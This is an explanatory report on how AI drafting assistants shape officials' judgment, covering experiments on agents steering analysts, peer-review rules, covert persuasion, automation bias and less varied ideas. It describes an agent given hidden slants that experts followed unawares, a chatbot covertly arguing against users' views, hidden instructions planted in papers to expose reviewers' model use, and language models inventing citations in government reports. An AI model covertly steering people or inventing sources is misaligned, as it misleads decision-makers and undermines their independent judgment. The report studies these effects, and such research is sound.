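In the study closest to a policy analyst's job, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to extend or end the programme. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the result was unfavourable.

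During their work, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its option, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

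The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of the choices the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no view by then, so the agent more often supplied a view than changed one. In 39% of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

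In their later explanations, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent, although 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If a deputy director had asked one of these analysts to justify the choice of measure, the analyst would have sincerely given a competent answer that the agent had supplied.

The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but with only 50 people making one recommendation each, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The earlier choices may matter more. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations using only the coin flips for the four technical choices. Always guessing the more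 common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. So an agent can steer a recommendation without arguing for it, and asking officials whether the tool influenced their conclusion would miss this.

Both options were defensible, so none of this was over-reliance. But the organisation loses the independent judgment it thinks it is getting when an analyst signs a paper.

The effect may well be smaller in a real department. The agent was instructed to take a side, and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They worked on a single task with made-up data. The team also registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, the difference was 72 points, so the effect could still be large after generous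 allowances for these limitations.

### Two large trials with almost no effect

The first contrary result comes from peer review. Each year the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks thousands of researchers to read papers, score them and advise on which to accept. As in clearance, a specialist with limited time judges someone else's document. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial conducted during reviewing for the 2026 conference.

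Reviewers worked under one of two rules. The stricter rule banned language models. The looser rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish reviews they had written themselves, but not to judge a paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points to make or draft the review. The trial took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the looser rule and moved a random tenth of them to the stricter one.

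The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the looser rule, a difference well within what chance could produce. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers were about equally confident under both rules, and reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer. In a second comparison, of 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each rule, the average difference in score was 0.002 points.

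In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one use that it did not allow. The true rates may be higher, because the survey excluded offenders the conference had already caught. It had caught them by hiding instructions in the papers that made a model insert telltale phrases into a review.

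The rule-breaking matters because the trial can show the effect of AI only if its two rules led people to work differently. They did, to some extent. The detector Pangram classified 51.8% of sampled reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as wholly or partly AI-written, against 64.6% from people assigned to the looser rule, a gap of about 13 percentage points. The trial's margin of error allows an average score difference of up to 0.07 points. If the rule affected scores only by changing how those 13 reviewers in every hundred worked, that would mean a change of about half a point for each of them. The survey suggests a much wider gap in AI use (22.5% against 91.5%), which would reduce the largest effect the trial could have missed to about a tenth of a point.

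An unchanged acceptance rate can also hide changes in individual decisions, since a model could make reviewers harsher on some papers and kinder to others. The trial is therefore good evidence that limited AI help does not make reviewers more lenient or more severe overall, but weaker evidence that each paper would have received the same decision without it.

The other contrary result concerns political opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

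The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracies, because people outside an experiment don't have to have one.

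### What could reconcile the results?

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can show which explanation is right, but some explanations fit better than others.

| Study | Did researchers plant a slant? | Were participants experts? | Did the work have real consequences? | What did the AI do? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Suggested text during writing | Nearly half a point out of five |
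| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Yes | In methods, not in farming | No | Helped with the analysis and argued for one option | 86% of choices followed the agent |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Explained papers and polished reviews, under the rules | None detected on decisions or scores |
| Velez and colleagues, covert arguments | Yes | No | No | Argued when the topic came up | 1 percentage point |
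| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Yes | No | No | Argued about the policy throughout | 21 percentage points |

A planted slant cannot be the whole explanation, because the covert chatbot had one and hardly changed anyone's judgment. Its absence may explain part of the ICML result, since a model's influence on different papers may cancel out if it has no consistent preference for accepting or rejecting them. But ordinary models do have consistent preferences in some kinds of work. When the farming study's agent ran without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Departments therefore can't assume that a tool is neutral just because nobody told it to take a side. The tests of slant in the drafts themselves also suggest this. It is still unknown how closely analysts would follow an agent that had a preference but no instruction to argue for it.

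Expertise doesn't explain the studies' different results well either. The analysts were experts in the methods they were choosing between, but they followed the agent. The estate agents knew their trade and still anchored on the listed price. However, ICML reviewers specialize in the subject of the papers, while the analysts were new to farm advice. An official who has run the bus subsidy for six years may resist a draft that would sway someone who joined the team in January, but experiments have yet to compare the two.

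The ICML reviewers were also the only group whose judgments had real consequences, for other people's careers and, if they broke the rules, for their own submissions. That might have made them more careful. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but a small payment is a weaker incentive than the risk of displeasing a minister. Officials who clear dozens of papers a week may also take care over the few that could cause trouble and get through the rest quickly.

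Firm opinions seem to protect people only partly from an AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 paper, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% where it agreed, whereas the analysts in the farming study changed theirs more than half the time. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison. But people in the second autocomplete experiment also shifted their views on the death penalty and fracking, even though many Americans have held opinions on these issues for years.

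The results probably differ mainly because the AI contributed more to the judgment itself in some studies than in others. Its contribution was large in the farming study and in the essays, where the agent or the autocomplete supplied arguments on the very question people had to answer. At ICML, the rules barred it from contributing to the verdict, and in the covert trial it could argue only when the policy came up in a conversation about something else. The gap between 1 and 21 points in the trial by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation, because the population and the policy were the same but the amount of direct argument differed. The AI's purpose was also hidden from one of the two groups, but hiding it seems unlikely to have made the argument twenty times weaker.

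If this explanation is right, the covert trial provides little evidence about drafting, because an official who asks for a submission on the bus subsidy has brought up the topic and gets a page of argument on it every time. The ICML result is more reassuring, but for a narrower use. Officials who ask a tool to explain a technical annex and correct the grammar of a finished submission are in roughly the same position as reviewers who kept to the looser rule. That rule prohibited the equivalent of asking for a first draft with a recommendation.

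The influence may not last, but officials may act on it before it fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. A minister may sign a submission within days of its drafting, while the effect is still strong, and the decision stands after opinions have drifted back. The submission also goes into the archive, where a later drafter or AI tool may start from its conclusion.

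It is uncertain how far these findings apply to officials. BIT's sample matched the general public and may have included a few public employees, but BIT did not select or analyse them as officials. Choi and colleagues' experts analysed policy interviews but did not advise a government. Researchers have measured the written attitudes of judges in Pakistan, who hold public office but do a different job. Officials also work in a clearance chain, while all of these experiments on reading and writing tested people one at a time or, at ICML, in small panels. A second reader might correct the first reader's drift towards the draft, or might see a confident submission under a colleague's name and take its conclusion as the colleague's own.

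## Do officials catch the errors in an AI draft?

Reviewers catch most simple mistakes in an AI's work but miss many errors that take knowledge to recognise. They also accept some wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly on their own. Most of the evidence comes from caseworkers, army cadets, doctors and paid online workers, though one large experiment recruited civil servants.

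Errors of fact are easier to study than slant because researchers can compare the draft with a right answer. If the cost of a journey is £4 in the evaluation of the bus scheme but £6 in the draft, they can check whether the deputy director notices the error.

### Why people stop checking

Checking every statement in a draft takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bus submission contains 40 factual statements, one of them wrong, and that comparing a statement with its source takes three minutes. Checking them all would take two hours. A deputy director with 20 minutes could check six or seven, and would have about a one in six chance of finding the error. Checking a few statements and trusting the rest is a sensible use of 20 minutes, but it will usually miss the error.

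In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), an influential review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias largely through attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. The review found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not prevent it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), other studies found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduced it. Officials who clear submissions face all of these conditions at once, so the net effect is hard to predict.

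People trust a tool more as it keeps getting things right, and up to a point they should. But a draft with an unnoticed error seems as reliable as one with no errors, so an official who checks less also finds fewer reasons to check more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more oversights of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

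### Wrong statements and missing ones

An error of commission means acting on wrong machine output, such as passing on the £6 figure. An error of omission means missing something because the output leaves it out, such as the finding that most routes serve villages with no other public transport.

The distinction comes from research on cockpits. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same one. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

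On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed about four of its six wrong instructions on average, although a glance at the gauges would have revealed the errors. They still gave more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with pairs in which both students were responsible for watching the screen. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. This suggests that a chain of officials clearing a draft may not catch more errors than one official would. But the comparison is loose, because the pairs shared a screen and had seconds to respond, while officials read a submission one after another and bring different knowledge to it.

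Both types of error also appear in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software gave no warning about a dangerous prescription, its users missed 28.7% more of the errors than participants without it.

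Omissions may be more dangerous in a briefing than wrong statements. As with the selective bus drafts, an official can't find them by checking each sentence, and has to work out what the draft should have included. The recent experiments on caseworkers, cadets and online reviewers tested only wrong advice, so the evidence on omissions comes mainly from studies of gauges and drug warnings, where there is a complete list of what the machine should have mentioned.

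### The caseworker experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on people who apply government rules for a living. The participants were 125 caseworkers, with four years of experience on average, from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps (officially called SNAP). These caseworkers advise clients on many programmes but don't decide applications.

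Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the team based them on mistakes from real cases. At least two experts verified each correct answer. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, worked without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

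The researchers collected the suggestions from language models in advance and chose whether each caseworker saw a correct or an incorrect one. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%. The results therefore don't depend on how good chatbots were in 2025, when the experiment took place.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% accurate) scored 57%, and those with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate scored 73%. The most accurate chatbots (96–100%) raised the score to 76%.

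The averages do not show the effect of a single wrong suggestion. For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The share of correct answers on these questions was as follows.

| Difficulty of the question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to 30%, which Gosciak and colleagues describe as a fall of about two-thirds. Many of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without the suggestion, so this is over-reliance in the strict sense. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

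The caseworkers also made the opposite mistake of not following correct suggestions. Their scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy but began to level off once that accuracy reached about 80%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100%.

Caseworkers may have made both mistakes because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. A caseworker who accepts about 70% of suggestions from any chatbot will accept too many from a bad one and too few from a good one.

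The researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other outside tool, so the experiment measured how well caseworkers recognised a wrong answer from memory, not how well they could have looked up the right one. An official who has the bus evaluation open and time to read it is better placed to catch an error. The wrong suggestions were also unusually persuasive, because experts had picked the most plausible ones. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, and officials at the end of a long day may read no more carefully.

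### Does experience help?

Experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores, but it mattered more for radiologists, whose training is longer and narrower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

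The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped a good deal, but with wrong suggestions even they were wrong more often than right. A tool that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases would also give users more chances to become suspicious than a good AI drafting assistant does.

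Those suggestions were only ratings, without the fluent reasons a language model gives. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

### Which errors reviewers notice

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 paid online workers a task that many junior officials would recognise. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept each figure or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

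Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to people who did not know the difference between two accounting methods.

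In the bus submission, writing a cost of £4.6 million where the source gives £6.4 million is like the confused digit, and a careful reader with the source would probably see it. Including money that councils would have spent anyway is more like the error about rules. The figure may exactly match one in the evaluation, so to catch the error the reader has to know that the cost should exclude that money.

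Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task and measured the effects on the last seven tables. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if people avoid effort. But their accuracy did not fall, because the extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark an error, and there was no difference after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

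The second feature was whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people treated the later figures, which is evidence against the idea that trust forms within minutes but gives little indication of the effect of months of good drafts. The third feature, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers, had no effect either.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, the team knew the attitudes of only 1,230 of the workers. It also could not randomly assign people to be sceptical, so another trait that sceptics share might explain the difference.

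### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, resisted wrong advice better than most. In 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice.

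The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Cadets dropped their own answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages look small partly because the AI was often right. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

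The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%). The public's rate hardly differed between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, they were better at the task than the comparison group from the start, and the two groups took the test three years apart. Knowledge of AI did not predict resistance to wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other differences, which counts against the view that a course on AI would be enough.

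The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. That figure is poor evidence of under-reliance. It seems too high, because it appears to count everyone who did not change their answer, including people whose answer was already right.

All participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A deputy director who opens a finished draft usually has not, and may find it harder to notice when they disagree with the text.

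### Three Dutch studies

The largest experiment on civil servants is part of *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. The paper reports three studies from the Netherlands, and a summary can easily miss how their results differ.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and asked them to make a decision about the teachers. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They counted it as automation bias if people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second and third studies, they also varied the ethnic background of the teacher with the poor prediction to test for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches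 a stereotype.

| Study | Participants | Did people follow the algorithm more than the human expert? | Did people follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No evidence of it | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No evidence of it | Yes, with both kinds of adviser |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

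The studies found selective adherence only among members of the public, who showed it as much with advice from people as with advice from an algorithm. The studies found no automation bias, as they defined it, in any group.

That definition is narrower than the usual one. The caseworker experiment compared people who saw suggestions with people who saw none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of the same advice. Their participants could have followed both sources far too often without showing automation bias under this definition. Their finding is good evidence that Dutch civil servants did not give an algorithm special authority, and the West Point study had a similar result. But their finding does not show that the civil servants would catch an algorithm's errors. The advice was also a prediction, without the argument that an AI draft contains.

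The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal, so they can't rule out that civil servants had always differed from the public on this task.

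In another experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not affect their trust. An officer with good intuition would catch errors this way. But if the officer and the system make the same mistake, their agreement makes it look more certain, and if only the officer is wrong, the officer ignores the correction.

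### Reports with invented sources

Several governments have published reports that cite works that do not exist. In May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by a commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist, and the *Washington Post* found markers in some of the web addresses in its citations that indicated the use of OpenAI's software. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and published a corrected version.

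Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the review, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version of October 2025 kept the same recommendations but disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The company agreed to repay part of its fee.

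The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in September 2025 that an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 citations to sources that did not exist. One was a film that appears in a university's style guide as a made-up example. The public record does not establish that a language model wrote these citations, although such models are known to invent references.

In each case, the people who wrote, reviewed and published the report missed errors they could have caught by searching for a title, which takes no expertise.

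Such incidents don't show how often checking fails. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many reports officials or contractors wrote with AI, which nobody has counted. It would also require counting the errors that reviewers caught before publication, which leave no public record, and those nobody has found yet. Outsiders also find invented references more easily than other mistakes. If a draft cites a real study but misstates its result, the error may go unnoticed for years, because only someone who knows the study would object.

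### When deferring gives better answers

Officials would do some tasks worse if they trusted these tools less and overruled them more. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the caseworker experiment, had a working version that got 76–82% of the same question sets right. Caseworkers who copied its answers would have scored about 30 percentage points above the unaided average. Gosciak and colleagues concluded that, with better chatbots on the way, people failing to use correct advice was a much larger problem than people following wrong advice.

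A reviewer improves a draft only by fixing more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI tool gets 95 of 100 facts right, and a reviewer fixes three of the five errors but also "corrects" five facts that were right. The final document has 93 correct facts, two fewer than the draft had. As the tool gets better, its drafts contain fewer errors to fix and more correct facts to spoil, so a reviewer who once improved them may start to make them worse.

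This also explains an apparent conflict between two of the experiments. Sceptics did better in the study by Beck and colleagues, where four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. Caseworkers who thought highly of the chatbot did better in the study by Gosciak and colleagues, where even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average caseworker working alone. Whether scepticism or trust helps depends on how often the tool is right compared with the person using it.

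On some questions that matter for policy, the best AI systems now forecast as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Few officials forecast as well as professionals, so an official who relies on instinct to overrule a leading bot's forecast of bus passenger numbers will probably make the forecast less accurate.

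The forecasting result doesn't mean that an official should accept whatever an AI drafting assistant writes about the future. The bots in the comparison were the ten best and worked as a team, while a department's assistant may be a single, older model with no track record on such questions. An official may also have information the tool lacks, for example that a bus operator is about to close. A tie is also no reason to rely entirely on either people or bots. If they make different mistakes, the average of their forecasts should be better than either alone.

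The argument for deferring to a tool is also a stronger argument against overruling it than against checking its work. A reviewer who opens the evaluation and corrects the draft's £6 to the £4 given there is very unlikely to make the document worse. Reviewers are more likely to do harm when they change a figure because it feels wrong. Caseworkers in the experiment had only their own knowledge to go on, so it was hard for them to tell when to overrule the chatbot.

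Average accuracy can also mislead, because some errors do much more harm than others. Even if a tool is right 98% of the time, officials may still need to fully check a number that commits the department to ten years of spending. To decide where checking is worthwhile, a department would need to know how accurate the tool and its own staff are on each type of task. It can find this out by planting known mistakes in test documents.

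### Judgments with no answer key

All of these arguments depend on there being a right answer. Officials can compare a forecast with what happens, and an expert can look up a benefit rule. Parts of the bus submission can be checked in the same way, such as how many people would lose their only bus and what renewal would cost. But no later event will show whether the minister gave the villages' journeys the right weight against other uses of the budget. So nobody can measure a tool's accuracy on that question, and its record on costs and forecasts is no reason to defer to it there. Over-reliance and under-reliance have no clear meaning there either, since both depend on who was right.

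Officials can still find faults in a value judgment. A recommendation may contradict the minister's priorities, treat two similar villages differently or depend on a false claim about passenger numbers. A tool could help find such faults, and it might even learn to predict what the minister would choose. A department could score those predictions. But a correct prediction does not give the minister a reason for the choice, and the minister has to defend it in parliament.

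In practice, drafts mix the two kinds of judgment. The sentence "renewal offers poor value for money" combines a cost, a forecast of passenger numbers and a view on how much it matters that someone without a car can get to hospital. An official who has good grounds to trust the tool's figures may accept the view along with them. Similarly, the analysts in the farming study adopted the agent's choice between two defensible measures of success. A reviewer can check the cost against the evaluation and the forecast against past passenger numbers, but also has to notice that the sentence includes a choice about what matters, which the minister may not have made.

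## Do AI drafts narrow the range of options considered?

In experiments, people who used AI to write stories, research proposals, business ideas and product pitches produced slightly more creative work on average than people who didn't, but their work was more alike. None of these experiments recruited policy staff or counted the options in a briefing. The closest evidence from officials comes from public consultations, where AI tools propose the list of themes.

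As with other omissions, checking the bus submission line by line would not reveal a missing option, such as minibuses that passengers book by phone.

### One official, a team and several departments

The range of options can narrow within one official's list, between officials, or between departments, and it can grow at one of these levels while shrinking at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five officials each work alone on the bus subsidy. Each lists three options, and together they list nine different ones, including bookable minibuses, taxi vouchers and opening school buses to the public. With an AI drafting assistant, each official lists five options, but the lists are nearly identical and the team's total falls to six. A department that looked only at the length of each list would miss this fall and conclude that the tool had helped.

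Something similar can happen between departments. If the transport and health ministries ask the same model how people without cars could reach a hospital, they may get the same answer, and each may treat the other's agreement as evidence for it.

Counting options can also mislead. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) uses a definition of diversity that covers how many kinds of thing a collection contains, how evenly it represents them, and how far apart they are. A submission that proposes renewing the subsidy at 100%, 90% or 80% of its present rate has three options, but they are close together. One that covers renewal in two pages and taxi vouchers in one line has a wider range of options but represents them unevenly.

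Some decision-makers already use chatbots to look for options. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, according to AlgorithmWatch. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats this four or five times. This probably gives him more options to consider, but it would narrow the range considered across the ministry if his officials were getting the same two or three ideas.

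### Experiments on stories, research and business ideas

The best-known experiment, reported in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), had 293 participants. Plot ideas from GPT-4 made individual writers' stories more creative, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI help did.

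Both effects can arise because everyone who asks a model for ideas draws on the same set of probabilities. The most likely ideas therefore recur, but each writer sees a plot that seems fresh and has no way of knowing that others have received something similar.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies. People with AI help scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people without it (Hedges' g), but the diversity of ideas between people was 0.86 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33 lower). The loss of diversity was about three times as large as the gain in individual creativity, although the two scales measure different things.

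The diversity figure is based on only six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 people in total. One of the four studies seems to compare stories written by people with stories written by models, rather than people working with and without AI help. The size of the effect also varied a good deal between experiments. But when Holzner and colleagues left out the most extreme result, the estimate was still −0.66 and clearly different from zero.

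Two of the four studies used tasks somewhat like policy work. In one, 310 academics came up with research proposals, and in the other, 355 business people worked on business ideas. The fall in diversity was statistically significant for academics but not for business people, though there are too few experiments to show that the groups really differ. The studies relied mainly on GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and generally measured how similar the texts were, which doesn't show whether a team missed an idea that would have worked.

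### What happens when originality pays

Participants in an online experiment have little reason to make their work different from one another's. If they accept the first suggestion because they want to finish, the experiment may exaggerate how much AI makes serious work more alike. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tests this possibility in two randomised trials with a newer model, GPT-5 mini.

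In the first trial, 200 people wrote a short story. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100–125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use an AI assistant however they liked, and the other half wrote alone. The researchers told half of each group that a bonus would depend on originality compared with other participants, and the rest that it would depend on technical quality. To measure how similar the texts were, they used seven embedding models, which convert similar texts into similar lists of numbers.

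The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. The AI's first full drafts were more alike still, so participants recovered some variety by editing and asking the AI again. In the story trial, they recovered nearly all of the variety in wording, but the stories remained more alike on many measures of meaning and style, even though participants had outlined them before the AI became available. An official who rewrites every sentence of an AI draft may likewise keep its structure, and therefore its list of options.

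The originality bonus made the AI-assisted pitches more diverse on six of the seven measures. The first drafts were more similar to one another than unaided writing was, and Jo and Raghavan calculated how much of this extra similarity remained in the final pitches. On the four general-purpose measures, 49–68% remained when the bonus rewarded quality and 15–19% when it rewarded originality, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences went the same way but were not statistically significant.

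When the bonus rewarded originality, people still used the assistant but kept less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% when the bonus rewarded quality.

Technical quality was lower when the bonus rewarded originality, though Jo and Raghavan describe the difference as "modest". They had another model, GPT-6 Luna, score each text from 2 to 8. Worse writing does not explain all of the extra variety, because pitches with the same score were still more diverse under that bonus. The scoring method may also account for part of the difference in quality. It gave marks for including facts such as the camera's battery life, so an unusual pitch that left one out would lose marks. A briefing that omitted the cost of renewal would deserve to lose marks too, but a department can require briefings to include certain facts without requiring them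 to offer the same options.

Only the most original participants could expect the originality bonus, whereas everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. The extra variety may therefore come partly from competition.

Most officials face incentives closer to the quality bonus. Reviewers in a clearance chain want clear, complete submissions in the house style, and nobody rewards a drafter for listing options that colleagues did not. Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that an office like this would get more uniform drafts from the same tool than an office that asked for alternatives. Experience with AI may not prevent this, since the participants who kept the most AI text also reported more experience of writing with it.

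### Who finds the themes in a consultation?

Listing the themes in a public consultation is similar to listing options, because a concern left off the list may not reach the briefing. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of a tool that proposes such lists.

In the first test, people and the tool analysed the same replies independently. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes people found, or 75%. About half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. These may have been themes people missed, minor points they chose to leave out, or inventions, and the evaluation did not distinguish between the three.

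The second test used four real consultation datasets with 198,000 responses. Officials and analysts started from the tool's list, read a random sample of responses, and changed the list where they disagreed. This time the tool's original list contained 90% of the 480 main themes in the final version. In two of the datasets, the officials added no main themes.

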